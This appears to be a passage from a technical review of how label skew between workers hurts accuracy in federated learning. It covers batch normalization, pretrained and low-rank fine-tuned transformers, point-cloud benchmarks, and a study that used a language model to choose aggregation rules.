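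Global statistics help only if they are up to date. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* proposes Federated BatchNorm, which normalizes with shared running statistics, and reports that it matched central training on CIFAR-10 at several levels of skew. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Federated BatchNorm did worse than ordinary batch normalization on every partition and reached at most 4.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Only ten of the 500 workers in those tests took part in each round, so the shared statistics came from a small and changing selection of the data.

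## Do pretrained and newer models still lose accuracy?

Pretrained networks still lose accuracy to label skew, though usually less than networks trained from scratch. A vision transformer fine-tuned on moderately skewed data ended 3 to 6 points below the same model trained on IID data. Newer architectures trained from scratch can lose as much as older ones. The two studies that seem to show no benefit from pretraining tested different things from the studies that found one.

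### A larger network trained from scratch

*TCT* (2022) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. FedAvg ran for 200 rounds, with five local passes in each. Central training reached 91.9% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent for FedAvg and the paper's proposed method.

| Partition | FedAvg | TCT |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, 0.5 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| Dirichlet, 0.1 | 82.6 | 89.2 |
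| Two classes per worker | 56.9 | 83.0 |
| One class per worker | 11.3 | 49.9 |

The comparison has no IID run, but on the mildest partition FedAvg is only 1.5 points less accurate than central training. Causes other than skew can therefore explain little of the 35-point gap when each worker has two classes.

The TCT method starts with 100 rounds of FedAvg. It then computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights for each image, and the workers fit a linear model using these gradients as fixed features. With two classes per worker, this recovers 26 of the 35 points of lost accuracy, so the network had learned much more during FedAvg than its accuracy reflected.

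The workers fit the linear model with SCAFFOLD, the drift correction that often failed in NIID-Bench. It also failed here on the full network, reaching only 46.8% accuracy with two classes per worker. On the linear model, however, more local steps made SCAFFOLD converge faster but could make FedAvg worse. This supports the earlier suggestion that SCAFFOLD fails in deep networks because their gradients change too quickly for its estimates to stay useful.

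*TCT* also reports that replacing its FedAvg stage with a good pretrained network closed the whole accuracy gap between its method and centralized training.

### Do the findings on pretraining conflict?

A pretrained network has already learned from other data, often ImageNet, before the workers start to fine-tune it. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Where to Begin?*, compared pretrained and random starting weights on both IID and skewed data. The gap between the two kinds of data was much smaller with pretrained weights. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, similarly found that pretraining can close the gap to central training, especially on skewed data. (They are not the group that designed hybrid batch normalization.)

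Two other studies point the other way:

| Study | Network | Layers trained | Skew | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Small convolutional network | All | One class per worker | Accuracy fell during federated training |
| Jimenez and colleagues | EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2 | Last layers only | Hellinger distance of 0.9 | Less accurate than a small network |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 | All | Dirichlet, 0.1 | Smaller gap to IID data |

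Zhao and colleagues started with a network already trained on the pooled CIFAR-10 images. Federated training could improve it only a little, so label skew could mainly lower its accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment used networks pretrained on ImageNet, which still had to learn the CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy can therefore fall during training in the first experiment and rise in the second, even if pretraining reduces the final loss in both.

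Pretraining appears to have roughly halved the accuracy loss in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy was about 20 points lower than with pooled SGD when the network was pretrained, compared with 37.7 points lower when it started from random weights. This comparison may not hold if accuracy was still falling when training stopped.

The algorithms differ too. Zhao and colleagues averaged the workers' models directly, while Nguyen and colleagues used FedAdam for this comparison. In FedAdam, the server treats the average change Δ (old weights minus new) as a gradient and applies the Adam optimizer to it:

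m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)Δ, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)Δ², then w ← w − η m/(√v + τ)

Here m is a running average of the changes and v is a running average of their squares, so each weight gets its own step size. The small constant τ prevents division by zero. Like server momentum, m combines updates from several rounds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tuned learning rates separately for random and pretrained weights, and replaced batch normalization with group normalization. Their result therefore shows that pretraining helps in a well-tuned system. It may help much less when each worker has only one class and the models are combined by plain averaging.

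### Training only the last layers

Jimenez and colleagues argue that their result arose because the few layers that workers trained became skewed toward each worker's classes, so the averaged layers represented the whole dataset poorly. Nguyen and colleagues also found that training only the last layer was much worse on CIFAR-10 than fine-tuning the whole network. However, a frozen network's features may not suit the new images, which would lower accuracy on IID data as well.

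*AFL* (2024) helps to separate these two causes. It keeps the pretrained layers fixed and computes the output layer by least squares. If X_k holds the features of worker k's images and Y_k their labels, the solution for the pooled data is

W = (Σ X_kᵀX_k)⁻¹ Σ X_kᵀY_k

Both sums run over workers, and neither depends on how the images are divided among them. The workers can therefore obtain the pooled solution in a single round, however skewed their labels are. In a test with 100 workers, the result differed from joint training by less than one billionth.

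On a partition with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the least-squares method reached 58.6% accuracy, FedAvg with a pretrained network reached 56.6%, and workers training alone averaged 12.0%. The two-point gap between least squares and FedAvg is only a rough estimate of the accuracy FedAvg loses to skew, because the two methods minimize different loss functions. Skew doesn't affect the least-squares result, so accuracy with frozen features can be as low as 58.6% even when skew has no effect.

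Freezing layers therefore doesn't necessarily cause the collapse that Jimenez and colleagues saw. Their workers trained on more strongly skewed data and made ten local passes per round, which gives the trained layers more time to drift. EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV2 also contain batch normalization, which could have lowered accuracy further if its statistics kept changing.

*Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning only the upper part of a pretrained model, with the rest frozen, worked better than updating all of it. Pretraining and partial fine-tuning together closed 30% to 75% of the gap between FedAvg from scratch and central training. That gap includes any loss FedAvg has on IID data, so the percentages do not measure recovery from skew alone.

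### Why does a pretrained start help?

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the workers' updates agreed, using gradient diversity:

Σ ‖Δ_k‖² / ‖Σ Δ_k‖²

Ten identical updates have a diversity of 0.1, and ten orthogonal updates of equal size have a diversity of 1. Diversity can be much larger if the updates cancel out. On CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the updates of randomly initialized networks were almost orthogonal, while those of pretrained networks were much less diverse. Workers that start with useful features for every class probably need to change fewer of them to fit their own data.

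The pretrained networks also started in flatter regions of the loss. Their highest curvature was 662 on CIFAR-10, compared with 4,843 for random weights, and 26 on FEMNIST, compared with 356. In the quadratic examples above, averaging was biased only when workers' curvatures differed, and curvatures can differ less when the loss is flatter. However, these measurements cover only the start of training.

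A lower initial loss can't be the whole explanation. One standard bound for FedAvg contains a skew term proportional to

(Fζ)^(2/3)/R^(2/3)

where F is the gap between the initial and the lowest possible loss, ζ measures the differences between workers, and R is the number of rounds. Halving F would cut this term by 37%. But pretraining sometimes raises the initial loss. For ResNet-18 on FEMNIST it was 6.58 with pretrained weights and 4.17 with random ones, probably because the pretrained network began with confident wrong answers.

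If pretrained workers drift less, they should also be able to train longer locally without losing accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that more local passes lowered the final accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when training started from random weights, but not when it started from pretrained ones. *Initialization Matters* analyses simple two-layer networks to explain why pretraining reduces the harm from differences between workers.

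### Vision transformers and low-rank fine-tuning

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns to combine information from them. *FedYolo* (2023) compared pretrained transformers of several sizes with central training and found that larger ones were more robust to differences between workers.

Workers often can't afford to train or send all the weights of such a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

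W = W₀ + BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix with r = 16, training updates 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

In *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the transformer ViT-base on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in styles such as clip art and sketches. In each of 50 rounds, five of the 50 workers made two passes over their local data. The skewed partition had a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table gives the mean of the separate accuracies for five styles, in percent.

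| Method | IID | Skewed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.0 | 68.9 | 4.1 |
| FedIT | 71.2 | 64.6 | 6.6 |
| FLoRA | 71.2 | 64.4 | 6.8 |
| FFA-LoRA | 70.6 | 64.4 | 6.3 |
| LoRA-Fair | 67.2 | 64.0 | 3.2 |
| FedGaLore, optimizer states not shared | 72.3 | 64.1 | 8.2 |
| FedGaLore | 72.6 | 68.2 | 4.4 |

Full fine-tuning loses 3.4 to 5.8 points of accuracy, depending on the style. FedIT, which averages the LoRA factors, loses 5.9 to 7.1. LoRA-Fair loses the least, but mainly because it is less accurate on IID data. On skewed data it is no better than the other LoRA methods.

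The partition that Peng and colleagues describe has an expected label distance of only about 1.0, though they call this skew severe. The small CIFAR-10 networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch lost less than three points of accuracy at a distance of 1.08. The comparison is rough because DomainNet has 345 classes and only a tenth of the workers took part in each round, but it gives no reason to expect pretrained transformers to be unaffected by skew.

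Averaging the LoRA factors B and A separately also introduces an error. Suppose B and A are single numbers, with B = 1 and A = 3 on one worker and B = 3 and A = 1 on another. Both workers' corrections, BA, equal 3, but the averaged factors are both 2, so their product is 4. The error grows as the workers' factors differ more, so label skew should increase it.

This error is probably not the main cause of the loss, because FLoRA and FFA-LoRA both avoid it and still lose about as much accuracy as FedIT. FLoRA averages the products BA, and FFA-LoRA keeps A fixed so that averaging B is exact. Peng and colleagues argue that averaging products has a different drawback, because the average of five rank-16 corrections can have a rank of up to 80, higher than any worker could have learned. The higher rank alone needn't raise the loss, since full fine-tuning has no rank limit.

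The same paper gives more direct evidence from an interpolation experiment, which fine-tuned transformers on skewed MNIST data and measured the loss along a straight line between two workers' models. The loss stayed low after full fine-tuning but rose higher after LoRA. Averaging the two models gives a model on this line, so if the loss rises there, the averaged model can be less accurate even if each worker's model is good.

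The optimizer also seems to matter. FedGaLore chooses its low-rank directions from recent gradients instead of fixing the form BA. Its workers use a version of Adam, which keeps running averages of squared gradients. Under label skew, these averages reflect each worker's own classes, much as local momentum does. When the server extracted the part of these averages common to all workers and sent it back, the accuracy loss fell from 8.2 to 4.4 points, while IID accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that mismatched optimizer states contribute to FedGaLore's accuracy loss.

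### Point clouds

Label skew also lowers the accuracy of classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, though the size of the loss is uncertain. In *Benchmarking Federated Learning & Knowledge Distillation for Point Cloud Classification*, Aiersilan (2026) trained PointNet++ from scratch on ModelNet40, a dataset of objects in 40 classes. Each object is a set of 1,024 points in space. Aiersilan sorted the training set by class and gave each of five workers one fifth of it.

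| Method | Accuracy (%) | Below central training |
|---|---|---|
| Central training | 92.3 | – |
| FedNova | 76.3 | 15.9 |
| FedProx | 71.0 | 21.2 |
| SCAFFOLD | 64.3 | 28.0 |
| FedAvg | 58.5 | 33.8 |
| FedAdam | 4.7 | 87.6 |
| Server momentum | 4.1 | 88.2 |

These gaps don't measure the effect of skew alone, because the federated runs had 20 rounds of five local passes while central training had 200 passes. There was also no federated run on IID data to separate the effect of skew from that of federated training itself.

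FedNova's lead is also hard to explain. FedNova is identical to FedAvg when all workers take the same number of steps, and here the workers had almost exactly equal amounts of data. The 17.8-point difference must therefore come mainly from something else, such as how the benchmark implements the two methods. This makes FedNova's 15.9-point gap a poor estimate of what correcting for skew can achieve.

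The near-chance results for server optimizers need similar caution. An accuracy of 4.05% means 100 correct answers among 2,468 test shapes. The largest classes have 100 test shapes each, so a network that gives the same answer for every shape can score this much. Yet server momentum greatly improved FedAvg in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, and FedAdam worked well for Nguyen and colleagues. Extreme skew may have contributed to the failure, but so could the short training and the choice of server learning rate.

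Aiersilan also found that knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate the shared model after federated training, can hide a loss of accuracy. One shared model had only 8.5% accuracy, but the smaller network reached 92.9% because it also trained on the correct labels of the pooled data. When the smaller network learned only from the shared model, its accuracy was also low.

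### Can a language model choose a better average?

In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) used a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to choose how the server combines the workers' models. Every ten rounds, the language model analysed the weights with short programs and wrote a new rule for averaging them. It could also test candidate rules on 500 labelled images at the server. Ten workers trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 60 rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

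| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | CIFAR-100, 0.5 | CIFAR-100, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.3 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 60.0 |
| FedReason | 87.8 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 88.2 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 62.4 |

FedReason gains 0.4 to 2.3 points over FedAvg, but SCAFFOLD is more accurate in all four settings. Without an IID run, these gains can't be expressed as a share of the total loss, but the drop in accuracy between the two levels of skew gives some indication. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by 21.6 points with FedAvg, 21.2 with FedReason and 17.7 with SCAFFOLD, so the new averaging rules recovered almost none of the additional loss. Results at the stronger skew also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points for FedReason.

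One failed rule gave more weight, for each class, to the output-layer values of workers that seemed to have images of that class. In a run without the 500 test images, the language model kept this rule throughout, and accuracy ended at 38.8%, compared with 73.8% for the full method on the same partition. In another run, the same rule made the classifier predict almost only one class until the language model removed the rule. These results fit the earlier argument that workers help partly by lowering the scores of classes missing from their data.

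The same effect led the language model to exclude two honest workers as attackers in a test where some workers trained narrower networks. Both excluded workers had no images of one class and had strongly lowered its score.
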